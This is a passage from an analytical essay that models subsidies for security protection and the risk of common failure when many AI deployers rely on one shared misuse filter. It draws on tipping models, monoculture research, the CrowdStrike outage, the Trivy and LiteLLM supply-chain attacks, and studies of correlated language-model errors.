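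and its total expected cost is

sᵢC + LΛᵢ/(Λᵢ + rᵢ).

If m of the other firms are unprotected, the difference between the expected losses without and with protection shows that firm i invests when

C < Lλrᵢ / [(λ + mqλ + rᵢ)(mqλ + rᵢ)].

The right-hand side falls as m rises, so firms reinforce each other's decisions to invest here too.

In Zhuang and Bier's model, firms differ only in their discount rates, so they all spread the same amount of harm. The number of firms subsidized therefore alone determines whether any tipping starts, though how far the cascade goes depends on which firms are chosen. Zhuang and Bier advise giving free protection to the firms least likely to invest otherwise.

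A version with ten firms shows why. The first firm will buy protection if at least one other firm has it, the second if at least two others do, and so on up to the ninth, which needs all nine others to have it. The tenth will never buy it. If the funder protects the tenth firm, the first follows, then the second, and so on until all ten are protected. If it protects the fifth, the first four follow and no others do. If it protects the first, nobody follows.

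A free offer open to everyone is likely to attract the keenest firms first, which is the worst order in this example. A funder can avoid that by approaching reluctant firms directly, if they will accept. When firms differ both in their reluctance and in the harm they spread, this advice can conflict with Heal and Kunreuther's, and the funder must compare the cascades each choice would start. This comparison can be hard to compute. Wang and colleagues, in *Who Should Pay the Cost*, proved that finding the best allocation is NP-hard in one version of a model of government cybersecurity subsidies, which means no known method solves every large case quickly.

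Zhuang and Bier's numerical example has 2,000 identical firms, with C = 10, L = 1,000, q = 0.01 and λ = 0.01. They choose the discount rate so that a firm invests if at most 1,199 others are unprotected. Without a subsidy, "all invest" and "none invest" are both equilibria. If the funder protects 799 firms for free, each of the remaining 1,201 faces 1,200 unprotected firms, and all of them may remain unprotected. If the funder protects 800, each of the remaining 1,200 faces 1,199 unprotected firms and finds it worthwhile to invest, so "all invest" is the only equilibrium.

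The numbers imply a discount rate of either about 2% or about 73%. At 2%, each firm faces an expected loss with a present value of about 907 if nobody invests, compared with a cost of 10 if everybody does. Even so, a funder whose budget ran out at 700 firms might persuade no other firm to invest.

Free protection also limits the effect of mistakes. Zhuang and Bier suppose that some firms fail to invest even when investing would be profitable. Without a subsidy, investing becomes unprofitable for all the other firms once 1,200 firms make this mistake. If 800 firms have free protection, there can never be enough unprotected firms to discourage a firm that decides correctly.

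Zhuang and Bier define total social cost as the firms' combined costs, including expected losses, plus the funder's spending. They state a theorem that giving more firms free protection never raises the firms' combined costs. In many numerical trials, total social cost did not rise either, as long as the funder could supply protection for no more than the firms would have paid and attacks were frequent enough to make "all invest" an equilibrium. They could not prove that this always holds, which would require showing that each additional free installation saves the firms at least C. *Impacts of subsidized security on stability and total social costs* (2010), a later journal article, concludes more cautiously that subsidies to error-prone firms "could" lower total social cost.

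The pattern breaks down if firms are patient enough and the subsidy is too small to lead the others to adopt protection. Suppose the discount rate in the example is 0.1% and the other numbers stay the same. When nobody has protection, one free installation costs 10 but lowers the combined expected loss of all 2,000 firms by only about 4.7, because attacks are so frequent that one more protected firm hardly delays anyone's loss. The funder would have to protect 1,739 firms before the rest followed. The first installation therefore costs more than it saves, but it still lowers expected losses slightly, so it does not raise risk.

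### Why adoption cannot raise risk

In the 2003 model, a firm escapes harm only if no bomb comes from its own check-in and none arrives from any other firm. These events are independent, so the chance that firm i escapes is a product with one factor for each firm:

(chance that firm i does not harm itself) × (chance that firm 1 does not harm it) × (chance that firm 2 does not harm it) × …

Suppose that firm k, which had no protection, now invests. The factor 1 − p in its own product rises to 1. In every other firm's product, the factor for harm from firm k rises to 1, from 1 − q/(n − 1) in the airline version or 1 − q in the computer version. No other factor changes. All the factors lie between 0 and 1, so raising one cannot lower a product. Each firm's chance of escaping a loss therefore cannot fall, and its risk cannot rise. A firm's risk stays the same if firm k posed no danger to it,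 or if it was certain to suffer a loss from another source.

The illustration with three airlines shows the effect at each step. All figures are expected losses, without the cost of screening.

| Airlines that screen | Airline 1 | Airline 2 | Airline 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 358.75 | 358.75 | 187.75 | 905.25 |
| 3 | 145 | 145 | 97.5 | 387.5 |
| 3 and 1 | 50 | 100 | 50 | 200 |
| All | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

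Total expected loss is the sum of the firms' expected losses, so it cannot rise either. If outsiders suffer a fixed amount of harm whenever a firm suffers a loss, their expected harm also cannot rise.

The chance of a very large loss needs a separate argument. We can describe any possible year by listing every bomb or virus that would enter the system if no firm had protection, and where each would go. When firm k invests, it removes everything that would have entered through firm k and adds nothing to the list. Any firm that still suffers a loss would therefore have suffered one without the investment. This holds for every possible list, so the investment cannot raise the chance of a very large loss, whether the threshold is two firms or two hundred.

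A subsidy also cannot raise risk by reducing adoption in the baggage-screening and computer-network versions of the model. It gives the firms that receive it more reason to invest, and each new adopter lowers X, which raises the other firms' thresholds, so firms that were already investing have no new reason to stop. Since more adopters can only lower risk or leave it unchanged, a subsidy cannot backfire in these versions under the definition used here. Vaccination works differently because protecting some people can lead others to go unvaccinated.

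The proof also holds when protection is imperfect. If a filter cut a deployer's chance of harming itself from 20% to 5%, the factor would still rise, from 0.8 to 0.95. Adoption therefore doesn't raise risk merely because the filter lets some harmful requests through. To raise risk, one firm's adoption would have to increase a danger elsewhere, as when attackers move to its neighbours, or introduce a new one, such as a fault that all adopters share.

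### A safe subsidy can still waste money

Suppose screening costs each of the two airlines 300, and each expects to lose 280 if neither screens. Screening at both airlines costs 600 and removes a total expected loss of 560, so the airlines and the funder together would be 40 better off if nobody screened.

A subsidy of just over 120 each would get both airlines to screen anyway. Each would then pay about 180 instead of expecting to lose 280, a gain of about 100, while the funder would spend about 240. Screening would stop every bomb at check-in, but it would cost 40 more in total than it saved. A fine of the same size for not screening would lead to the same net loss of 40, but the airlines would bear it, since each would pay 300 to avoid an expected loss of 280.

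The funder could also make a mistake by considering one airline at a time. When the first airline screens, its own expected loss falls by 180 and the other's by 80, a combined reduction of 260. When the second also screens, the remaining 300 is removed. If each installation costs 290, the second looks worthwhile once the first is in place, but the two together cost 580 and save only 560.

These sums count only the airlines' losses. If each crash also did 100 of damage to people on the ground, the expected loss for each unprotected airline would rise from 280 to 308, and screening at 300 would be worth the money. When outsiders bear most of the harm, as in the chatbot illustration, a funder that compared a filter's price only with the deployers' own losses would reject many filters worth buying.

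## When many deployers rely on one filter: the mathematics of common failure

In Kunreuther and Heal's model, protection only removes dangers. But a deployer that replaces its own misuse filter with a shared one adds the danger of common failure, in which one fault disables a safeguard for all its adopters at once.

### Ten deployers, one filter

The numbers in this illustration are invented. Ten deployers each start with their own filter, which has a 10% chance of failing in any year, independently of the others. A shared filter has only a 5% chance of failing, but it fails for all its adopters together. A deployer that adopts it drops its own filter. Let m be the number of adopters, from 0 to 10.

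The expected number of failures is 0.05m + 0.1(10 − m) = 1 − 0.05m, so it falls with every adopter, from 1.0 to 0.5. But the chance of five or more failures in the same year rises from 0.16% with ten separate filters to 5% with full adoption. The 0.16% is the same as for the ten chatbot companies (252 × 0.1⁵ × 0.9⁵, or 0.149%, for exactly five, plus 0.015% for six or more).

Now suppose that harm grows with the square of the number of failures. One failure does 1 unit of harm, two do 4 and ten do 100. If N is the number of failures in a year, expected harm is the average of N², which equals the variance of N plus the square of its mean.

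- The adopters all fail or none do, so they contribute m² × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475m² to the variance.
- The other deployers fail independently and contribute (10 − m) × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.9 − 0.09m.
- The square of the mean is (1 − 0.05m)² = 1 − 0.1m + 0.0025m².

The sum is

expected harm = 1.9 − 0.19m + 0.05m².

| Adopters | Expected failures | Chance of five or more failures | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
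| 0 | 1.00 | 0.16% | 1.90 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.13% | 1.76 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.23% | 1.72 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.77% | 1.78 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 2.3% | 1.94 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 5.0% | 2.20 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 5.0% | 5.00 |

Expected harm is lowest with two adopters, exceeds its starting level with four and reaches 5.0 with ten. When m deployers have already adopted, one more adopter changes expected harm by 0.1m − 0.14. The first adopter therefore lowers it by 0.14 and the second by 0.04, but the third raises it by 0.06 and the tenth by 0.76. Harm rises even though every adopter's own filter improves by the same amount, because each new adopter adds to the number of deployers that fail together.

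Even two adopters raise the chance of five or more failures from about one in 610 to one in 430. If five failures count as a very large loss, a subsidy that stopped at two adopters would backfire under the definition used here, even though it would lower expected harm. Someone who accepts the square as a full measure of harm would ignore this increase, because the square already gives large failures extra weight.

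### What would reverse the result

If harm is proportional to the number of failures, each additional adopter reduces it, and full adoption halves it. A funder should therefore want every deployer to switch if it expects ten simultaneous incidents to do exactly ten times the damage of one.

If harm grows as N raised to some power, full adoption is worse than none when the power exceeds about 1.4, so harm does not have to grow as fast as the square. At a power of 1.4, doubling the number of simultaneous failures multiplies the harm by about 2.6, and ten failures do 25 times as much harm as one.

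A good enough shared filter also reverses the result. If it fails with probability s, expected harm under full adoption is 100s, which is below 1.9 only if s is below 1.9%. A replacement that is twice as reliable as the filters it replaces is therefore not enough, and it has to be about five times as reliable. For n deployers whose own filters fail with probability p, the condition is

s < p² + p(1 − p)/n.

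With two deployers, the shared filter can fail up to 5.5% of the time. That maximum falls to 1.9% with ten deployers and about 1.1% with a hundred. As the number of deployers grows, it approaches p², or 1%, the chance that two particular deployers' own filters would both fail in the same year.

### Adding a filter instead of replacing one

Suppose each deployer keeps its own filter and adds the shared one, so a harmful request has to get past both. If the shared filter works, there are no failures. If it fails, which happens 5% of the time, the deployers have only their own filters, and expected harm is 1.9, as before. Overall expected harm is therefore 0.05 × 1.9 = 0.095, one-twentieth of the starting level. The chance of five or more failures falls to about one in 12,000.

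The same shared filter thus raises expected harm to 5.0 when it replaces adopters' old filters and lowers it to 0.095 when it is added to them. Between these extremes, expected harm depends on how many adopters keep their old filters. If all ten take the shared filter and five keep their own, expected harm is 1.54, which is still an improvement. If only four keep their own, it is 2.07.

The figure of 0.095 depends on the assumption that requests that defeat the shared filter are no more likely than others to defeat the deployers' own filters. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much such an assumption can matter. If ten safety techniques each fail 10% of the time and an accident requires all ten to fail, the chance of an accident is one in ten billion when the failures are independent and 10% when they always happen together. Dung and Mai compared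 seven techniques for training safe AI systems against seven general ways such techniques can fail, and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of these weaknesses.

Some overlap is likely with filters too. Suppose that whenever the shared filter fails, each deployer's own filter has a 50% chance of failing, while its overall chance of failing stays at 10%. The ten separate filters would then tend to fail in the same years, so expected harm without the shared filter would be 2.66 instead of 1.9. Adding the shared filter would lower it to 1.38, a cut of about half, compared with 95% if the filters failed independently. Overlap can make an additional filter useless but not harmful, because a second filter can only block requests that the first would have let through.

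That argument covers only failures to block. A filter that every request must pass through can also fail by blocking everything, and for this kind of failure, adding the shared filter is the worse choice. If 10% and 5% were the probabilities that the filters shut down the service, and harm again grew with the square, adding the shared filter would raise expected harm from 1.9 to 6.8. Deployers can avoid this by letting requests through when the shared filter does not respond, as long as their own filter still checks them.

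Adding a filter also has more drawbacks than replacing one. The deployer pays for two checks on every request, users wait longer, and two filters that each wrongly block 1% of harmless requests will together block nearly 2%. A deployer that receives a free filter therefore has good reasons to switch the old one off.

### When ten failures do more than ten times the harm

For much AI misuse, a reasonable first guess is that harm is proportional to the number of failures. If a failed filter lets people produce sexualised images of real women, twice as many failures probably mean about twice as many victims. The same is true of small frauds.

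For the most dangerous requests, harm may grow more slowly than the number of failures. Somebody who wants instructions for making a weapon needs only one deployer to provide them, and a second copy adds little, so total harm depends on whether any filter fails. If somebody can try ten separate filters in turn, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. If all ten deployers use the shared filter, the chance is 5%. So for the misuse that worries governments most, replacing ten mediocre filters with one better one could greatly reduce the risk, even though the deployers would all fail together.

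Harm grows faster than the number of simultaneous failures when victims or deployers rely on help that is in limited supply. Suppose one team repairs one system a day. Ten failures spread over the year cause ten days of downtime. If all ten happen on the same morning, the last system is down for ten days, and total downtime is 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 days. A company that puts identical software on every machine in its network faces the same problem, and will standardise too much if it counts only the gains from compatibility.

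A shared filter partly avoids this queue, because the vendor can repair it for everybody with one update, while ten separate filters need ten repairs. The queue forms instead among the teams that deal with what got through, such as fraud investigators, hospital staff and the police. If these teams can handle three incidents a year at the normal cost, full adoption does more harm than no adoption once each further incident costs about two and a half times as much as usual.

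Financial markets are a clearer case of harm that depends on timing. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026) models retail investors who take advice from AI agents built on a few foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products build on. When the agents react alike to the same news, their clients sell at the same time. Prices fall because there are too few buyers, and the agents use the lower prices in their next risk check. The same sales spread over several weeks would move prices much less.

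Harm can also rise steeply when people lose their alternatives. A user whose chatbot has failed can normally go to another company, but not if the others have failed for the same reason. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a few models now underpin applications in healthcare, finance and education, so a single fault could affect all these sectors at once.

The result also depends on the period over which failures count as simultaneous. The illustration treats a failure in January and another in November as if they happened together, which makes separate filters look worse than they are. If failures compound each other only when they fall in the same week, expected harm over the year with m adopters is about 1 − 0.1m + 0.05m². It is lowest with one adopter, who shares the filter with nobody, and returns to its starting level with two. If this narrower window is right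 and harm does grow with the square of the number of simultaneous failures, replacing separate filters with a shared one that fails 5% of the time hardly ever reduces expected harm.

### How a market passes the best level of adoption

A deployer choosing for itself compares its own filter's 10% chance of failure with the shared filter's 5%. If prices are equal, it switches to the shared filter, and so do the other nine. Expected harm is then 5.0, compared with 1.72 if only two had switched. If one deployer then went back to its own filter, it would lower expected harm by 0.76 but double its own risk.

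Too many deployers adopt the shared filter because the extra harm from simultaneous failures falls on others. If each failing deployer's loss instead grew in proportion to the number of deployers that failed with it, the deployers would bear all the harm themselves. Once two had adopted the shared filter, a third would expect to lose 0.185 by adopting it and 0.180 by keeping its own, so adoption would stop at two without intervention.

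Tipping can produce the same excess even when the shared filter is too expensive for anyone to adopt first. Suppose a failure costs a deployer $1 million, so switching saves it an expected $50,000 a year. The shared filter costs $65,000 a year more than the deployer's own filter. Suppose also that the shared filter is worth $10,000 more to the next adopter for each deployer already using it, because engineers already know it and customers have begun to ask for it. These numbers are also invented.

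| Existing adopters | Gain to the next deployer from switching |
|---|---|
| 0 | −$15,000 |
| 1 | −$5,000 |
| 2 | $5,000 |
| 3 | $15,000 |

Without a subsidy nobody switches, and expected harm stays at 1.9. If a funder calculates that two adopters would be best and pays two deployers to switch, a third then gains $5,000 by switching and does so without a subsidy. The fourth gains more, and the process continues until all ten have adopted and expected harm is 5.0. If the funder had paid only one deployer, nobody else would have followed, and expected harm would have been 1.76. In Kunreuther and Heal's model, tipping lets a small subsidy have the same effect as a large one, but in this example it means the funder loses control over where adoption stops.

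Early work on computer security describes the same pressure to use what others use. In *CyberInsecurity*, a report for a trade association that had long opposed Microsoft in antitrust disputes, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) pointed out that people had to use Microsoft Office because the people they exchanged documents with used it. Windows made up 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002.

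### The argument over monoculture

Geer and colleagues called this situation a monoculture, by analogy with a farm that plants a single crop. They distinguished redundancy from diversity. Redundancy, such as a backup generator, protects against random faults, but only diversity protects against an attack that works on every copy, because the backup has the same weakness. They also held that risk grows "faster than linear", meaning faster than the number of computers, but they based this on rules of thumb about the value of networks, not on measured damage.

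Their main remedy was to cap any operating system at 50% of the installed base in government or in a critical industry. The same cap would be too loose in the ten-deployer illustration, because five adopters already bring expected harm to 2.2, above its starting level, and a single failure of the shared filter disables half the market.

Bruce Schneier, who helped write the report, later became more doubtful about diversity. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (Schneier, 2010), he argued that one operating system locked down by experts is far more secure than two set up by less expert administrators. He added that two systems are little better than one, since the diversity that protects potatoes in South America comes from hundreds of varieties.

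The computer scientists Ken Birman and Fred Schneider reached a similar view when the US Air Force was planning to put almost identical software on all its new desktop computers. Schneider's report on a 2007 workshop about the plan, *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (2008), sets out their analysis of three kinds of attack.

| Kind of attack | What it exploits | Effect of identical software |
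|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Mistakes in how administrators or users set up a system | Helps, because experts can prepare one setup carefully |
| Technology | Flaws in the software itself | Hurts, because one flaw exists everywhere |
| Trust | One machine's confidence in another | Helps, because varied machines give the attacker more ways in |

Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, recommended that the Air Force go ahead because they believed configuration attacks were the most common, though they admitted they had no data on this. They expected attackers to turn to software flaws once the easier route was closed. To defend against this, they proposed automated diversity, in which a tool makes random changes to each copy of a program, such as where it stores things in memory, without changing what the program does. An attack written for one copy then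 usually crashes the others instead of taking them over. Birman and Schneider concluded that a monoculture combined with automated diversity is a sensible defence.

Much of this applies to misuse filters. A small deployer that chooses its own thresholds and categories can easily get them wrong, and a vendor's defaults would prevent many such mistakes. But the shared model would still be a single target. A vendor could vary the model slightly for each customer, though it is less clear that this would work than it was for computer memory. An attack on a program often depends on exact addresses, while a misleading request depends on meaning, which every variant would be designed to interpret in the same way.

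The best-known mathematical model of monoculture is about hiring, and in it a shared tool does harm without any attack or accident. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a vendor's ranking, which is more accurate than the firm's own but the same for every customer. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available. If both use the vendor, the second firm gets the vendor's second choice. If it had made its own ranking, it might have spotted a good candidate whom the vendor had placed too low.

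Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that sharing a ranking can leave both firms worse off under two conditions. The firm that hires second must do better with an independent ranking than with an equally accurate shared one, and it must also do better when its competitor's ranking is less accurate. Then, however accurate the firms' own rankings are, there is a more accurate shared ranking that each firm will choose whatever the other does, even though the people they hire would be better on average if neither used it. This resembles Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everybody's journey slower. In one example with three candidates, the loss is about 4%. The conditions do not always hold, and under one standard model of ranking errors, sharing makes no difference.

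The result applies to filters only in part. A tool can be better for each user and worse for all of them together, even if nobody makes a mistake, but independence has the opposite effect. Independent rankings help in hiring because a good candidate needs only one firm to recognise them. Independent filters at different deployers give a dangerous request more chances to get through, and it needs only one deployer to let it through.

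Raghavan has since argued that the danger is smaller than critics suppose. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, cite work showing that, when firms can choose between shared and independent rankings, the best possible outcome is at most twice as good as the one they reach. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a tight bound for a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare there. In these markets, a firm that relies on the same ranking as its competitors ends up with worse employees, so it has a reason to use a different one. Deployers have no such reason when outsiders bear the harm from simultaneous failures, so I don't expect these reassuring results to apply to them.

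Hedden and Raghavan's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that models favouring diversity usually assume that separate decision-makers make independent mistakes. They consider this implausible for both people and algorithms. The same criticism applies to the ten-deployer illustration. If the ten separate filters always failed together, expected harm without the shared filter would be 10, and full adoption would halve it. Expected harm is the same with separate filters as with the shared one when the failure of one separate filter raises the chance that any other given filter fails in the same year from 10% to about 44%. Above that level, the separate filters already fail together so often that switching to a better shared one reduces expected harm, even if harm grows with the square of the number of failures.

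We have reason to expect separate filters to share some failures. In an experiment described in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), programs written separately by AI coding agents often failed in the same way. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) warns that buying from different providers does not remove correlated failures among capable models. A funder therefore needs to know how similar the existing filters are before it can predict what a shared one would change.

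Hedden and Raghavan also suggest combining the separate algorithms into one for everyone to use. In their hiring simulations, with 1,000 candidates, a shared ranking that averaged all the firms' estimates did best, separate rankings came close behind, and a single ordinary ranking did worst. For filters, the vendor would run several different checks for its customers, adding checks instead of replacing them. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that such combinations are practical, since somebody has to pay for all the components.

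Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, measure risk by expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst few percent of cases. They prove that a fault in a shared model keeps this measure above a certain floor, however many AI agents there are. In the case of the filters, adding deployers with separate filters lowers the expected share that fail in the worst years, because independent failures average out. With ten separate filters, an average of 3.3 deployers out of ten, or 33%, fail in the worst 5% of years. With a thousand, the share falls to about 12%. With one shared filter, it is 100% for both ten and a thousand deployers.

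Nagaraj and Lee also show that giving agents different models may not be enough to prevent common failure. In another version of their mathematical model, the agents share nothing and their individual faults are independent, but each agent is influenced by what the others do. If a fraction λ of the harm in the group feeds back into each agent's behaviour, average harm is 1/(1 − λ) times what it would be without feedback. If λ rises from 0.2 in calm periods to 0.6 under stress, harm doubles across the whole group at once, however many agents there are. Dividing the agents into groups that do not share the same stress would reduce this danger, but giving them different models would not. Nagaraj and Lee describe the rise in λ under stress as a conjecture that no experiment has yet tested.

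## What failures of shared software and AI models have shown

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. CrowdStrike's product, Falcon, runs on customers' machines and watches for signs of attack, so airlines, banks and hospitals lost the use of computers because of software they had installed for protection. The outage gives real figures for how many adopters a single fault reaches, which was an assumption in the ten-deployer illustration.

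### The CrowdStrike outage

CrowdStrike updated Falcon in two ways. New versions of the program went to the company's own staff first, then to early adopters and then to everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Files that helped Falcon recognise new kinds of attack went out much faster, without these stages, and customers could not delay them in the same way. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released the faulty file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27.

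The file had 21 input fields and the program was built for 20, so the program tried to read a value that did not exist and Windows crashed. The *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (CrowdStrike, 2024) traces the crash to several weaknesses that had to coincide. CrowdStrike's checking software approved the file, the program had no protection against reading past the end of its data, and nobody had tested a file that set a specific condition for the 21st field. Four earlier files of the same type had worked without revealing the problem.

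The 8.5 million machines were less than 1% of those running Windows, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024), but many belonged to organisations that run critical services. The insurer Parametrix estimated in *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) that the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, lost $5.4 billion directly. The six airlines among them lost about $143 million each and the affected manufacturers about $6 million each. The total comes from Parametrix's own model and excludes Microsoft, smaller companies and knock-on losses. The outage affected fewer than 1% of all companies with cyber insurance, according to an estimate by the broker Guy Carpenter that Fortune (2024) reported.

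The fault did not reach every adopter. In testimony printed in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *An Outage Strikes* (2025), Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike said that 298 Fortune 500 companies were CrowdStrike customers in April 2024. Parametrix found that the outage disrupted about 125 Fortune 500 companies. If both numbers are right, it hit at most 42% of CrowdStrike's customers in that group. Apple and Linux machines were unaffected, as were any machines not connected during the 78 minutes. In the ten-deployer illustration, if a fault in the shared filter had only a 42% chance of reaching each adopter, expected harm under full adoption would be about 1.0 instead of 5.0, which is less than the 1.9 for ten separate filters.

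Overall market share poorly predicted how concentrated the damage would be. CrowdStrike had 17.7% of the market for this kind of software in 2023, yet the outage disrupted all six airlines in the Fortune 500 and about three-quarters of its health and banking companies. This supports Geer and colleagues' idea of measuring concentration within each critical industry. A misuse filter used by a small share of all chatbots could still protect most of those that give medical advice.

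The best measurements of simultaneous failure come from hospitals. Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, used internet scans they had already set up to detect ransomware attacks, and found disruption at 759 of 2,232 American hospitals. Outages of one type of connection to patient records rose from an average of six a day in the previous two weeks to 128 on 19 July. Independent failures would almost never cluster like this. Of the 1,098 services that went down, 239 directly concerned patient care, including fetal monitoring and access to scans. The internet scans detect systems that stop responding, so they do not show whether any patient came to harm or whether staff worked around the problem.

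People who were not CrowdStrike's customers also bore some of the risk. In some American cities, emergency call centres could take calls but not use their computers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *CrowdStrike IT Outage*.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file quickly, but this did not fix machines that had already crashed. At first, somebody had to repair each one by hand. CrowdStrike introduced automated repairs on 22 July, and about 99% of the usual number of Windows machines were back online by 29 July. Most of the hospital services that Tully and colleagues timed recovered within six hours, but about 8% took more than two days. Likewise, a vendor can repair a misuse filter on deployers' machines with a single update only if those machines can still receive it.

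The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) found that the CrowdStrike outage disrupted the firms it regulates to varying degrees but did minimal harm to consumers. In *CrowdStrike outage*, the FCA advised firms to consider releasing updates to one group of users at a time. Some firms were considering a mixture of operating systems, so that one fault could not stop every machine. At the congressional hearing, Representative Bennie Thompson called for more diversity among vendors, and Representative Eric Swalwell pointed out that an update from another security company, Symantec, had crashed its customers' computers in 2007. Symantec then began to release updates in stages. CrowdStrike made the same change for its attack-recognition files only after its own outage, 17 years later.

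Gradual release works well against obvious faults. If the first thousand machines crash, the vendor can stop the update before it reaches the next million. Gradual release would do much less against an update that makes a misuse filter miss some harmful requests, because nobody may notice until a misuser finds the gap, and by then every adopter would have the update. Delaying updates can also weaken protection. Customers could pause CrowdStrike's updates altogether, but CIS warned in its *Guidance for CrowdStrike Windows Outage* that Falcon would then become less effective over time.

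### When attackers compromise the shared tool

CrowdStrike's outage was an accident. *Cyber Resiliency* (2024), a review by the US Government Accountability Office, compares it with the SolarWinds attack, in which intruders entered several federal networks through widely used network-management software. A similar attack in March 2026 began with a security tool and spread to a component used in many AI systems.

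Developers use Trivy to scan their software for security weaknesses. On 19 March a group called TeamPCP replaced almost all the published versions of one Trivy component with malicious ones. Kaspersky's *Supply chain attack via Trivy and LiteLLM* notes that the release information did not visibly change. Users who had deliberately stayed on an older version could therefore run the attackers' code too.

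The company behind LiteLLM, a package that gives applications access to many companies' AI models through one interface, used Trivy to check its software. On 24 March, two versions of LiteLLM containing code that stole passwords and access keys appeared on PyPI, the public index from which programmers download Python packages. In its *Security Update* (2026), the company said it believed the attack had started with the Trivy compromise. It said the two versions had been available for about 40 minutes, but an NHS Digital alert gives almost three hours.

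Early reports probably blamed LiteLLM for too much of the damage. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026) attributes more than 2,500 exposed organisations and 434,000 affected software pipelines to LiteLLM. Codekeeper's *Trivy Compromise, Not LiteLLM, Drove Most of the March Supply Chain Exposure* reports that the security firm SOCRadar identified 2,188 exposed organisations and found that attackers had taken data from 95% of them before the malicious LiteLLM versions appeared. LiteLLM could therefore have been the original source for only about 110 of these organisations, and the security scanner Trivy was the main route to the rest. Many of the exposed organisations may have changed their passwords and keys before anybody used the stolen ones.

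Many customers who installed the LiteLLM package themselves without fixing its version were affected in March, while those who had LiteLLM run the software for them or used its official container image, which fixes the exact version of every component, were unaffected. LiteLLM then rebuilt its release process with stronger controls and began signing its container images so that customers could check that the images were genuine.

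These changes did not prevent a second attack. LiteLLM (2026) reported that its own release process built, signed and published a malicious version on 21 October. Container images had been safe in March, but this version was also published as one. A customer who checked the signature would presumably have found it valid. Customers who stayed on earlier versions or used the private enterprise edition were not affected. LiteLLM found that the attacker had needed to defeat several independent security controls.

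A protective component can also create a weakness even if no one attacks it. In March 2026, LiteLLM reported a flaw that affected some filters its customers had written. When one of these filters returned an entire request, LiteLLM's logs could include access keys in plain text, which administrators and anyone with access to the monitoring system could read. As argued in the previous section, an additional filter can only block more requests, but the software around it can still leak data.

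Most of the faults in LiteLLM's reports affected far fewer adopters. A memory fault in September caused an outage at one large customer, because it did harm only when two other systems failed at the same time. A fault in July doubled or tripled some customers' daily spending, but only on two versions of LiteLLM and one route to Anthropic's models. Adopters configure the same tool differently and update it at different times, so they do not share all of its faults.

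### Whether AI models make the same mistakes

Using different filters protects deployers from common failure only if the filters miss different requests. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked for shared mistakes among general-purpose language models. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. They left out questions that either model got right, because two good models agree on most questions by being correct.

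| Source of the answers | Models | Questions | Agreement if wrong answers were random | Average agreement found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 13% | 42% |
| Stanford's Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 33% | 60% |

Almost every pair of models agreed more often than random choice would predict. Random choice is a weak baseline, though, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so part of the agreement may come from the questions rather than the models.

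Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture shared more mistakes. Accurate models also shared more mistakes with each other, even if different companies had built them. On the Helm questions, two models of average accuracy from different companies gave the same answer to about 60% of the questions that both got wrong. That share was only 2 percentage points higher if the models came from the same company, but about 13.5 points higher if both were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On the Hugging Face questions, a shared company added about 7 points and a shared architecture about 8, while the same increase in accuracy added 5. One pair of models, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

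Kim and colleagues summarise two other studies from 2025 with similar findings. Goel and colleagues used a different measure of similarity and also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Wenger and Kenett found that language models' answers to creative tasks resemble one another much more than people's answers do.

Kim and colleagues also simulated the effect on hiring, using 20 models to rate real résumés. Each of 20 firms interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms had chosen at random, 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview, compared with 75% if all the firms had used the same model. When the firms used a variety of models, the figure was about 20%, so variety removed most of the effect of sharing a model, but far from all of it. Some of the rejected applicants were presumably unsuitable, so not all of the 20% were rejected by mistake.

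Greater accuracy can be worth some loss of variety. In a version of the simulation where each firm could hire only one person, firms found the best candidates when they used the latest model from each of several companies. These models were more accurate than models picked at random, though their mistakes were more alike. The firms did worst when they all used the same randomly chosen model.

These experiments tested general-purpose models, and their main measure would not work for misuse filters. A filter gives only two answers, so two filters that miss the same harmful request always agree on it. A better measure is how often both miss the same request, which anyone who has run several filters on the same test set can already calculate. Since many filters share base models or training data, a weakness in one may well carry over to others.

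### Whether shared services are more reliable

A vendor with thousands of customers has more expertise than a small deployer. It can also learn from an attack on one customer how to protect the rest. Meyers called this "community immunity" when he described CrowdStrike's network to Congress. He was speaking for the seller and gave no figures for the benefit, but the argument is plausible. The fast updates that caused the outage also allowed CrowdStrike to protect all its customers soon after it detected a new kind of attack.

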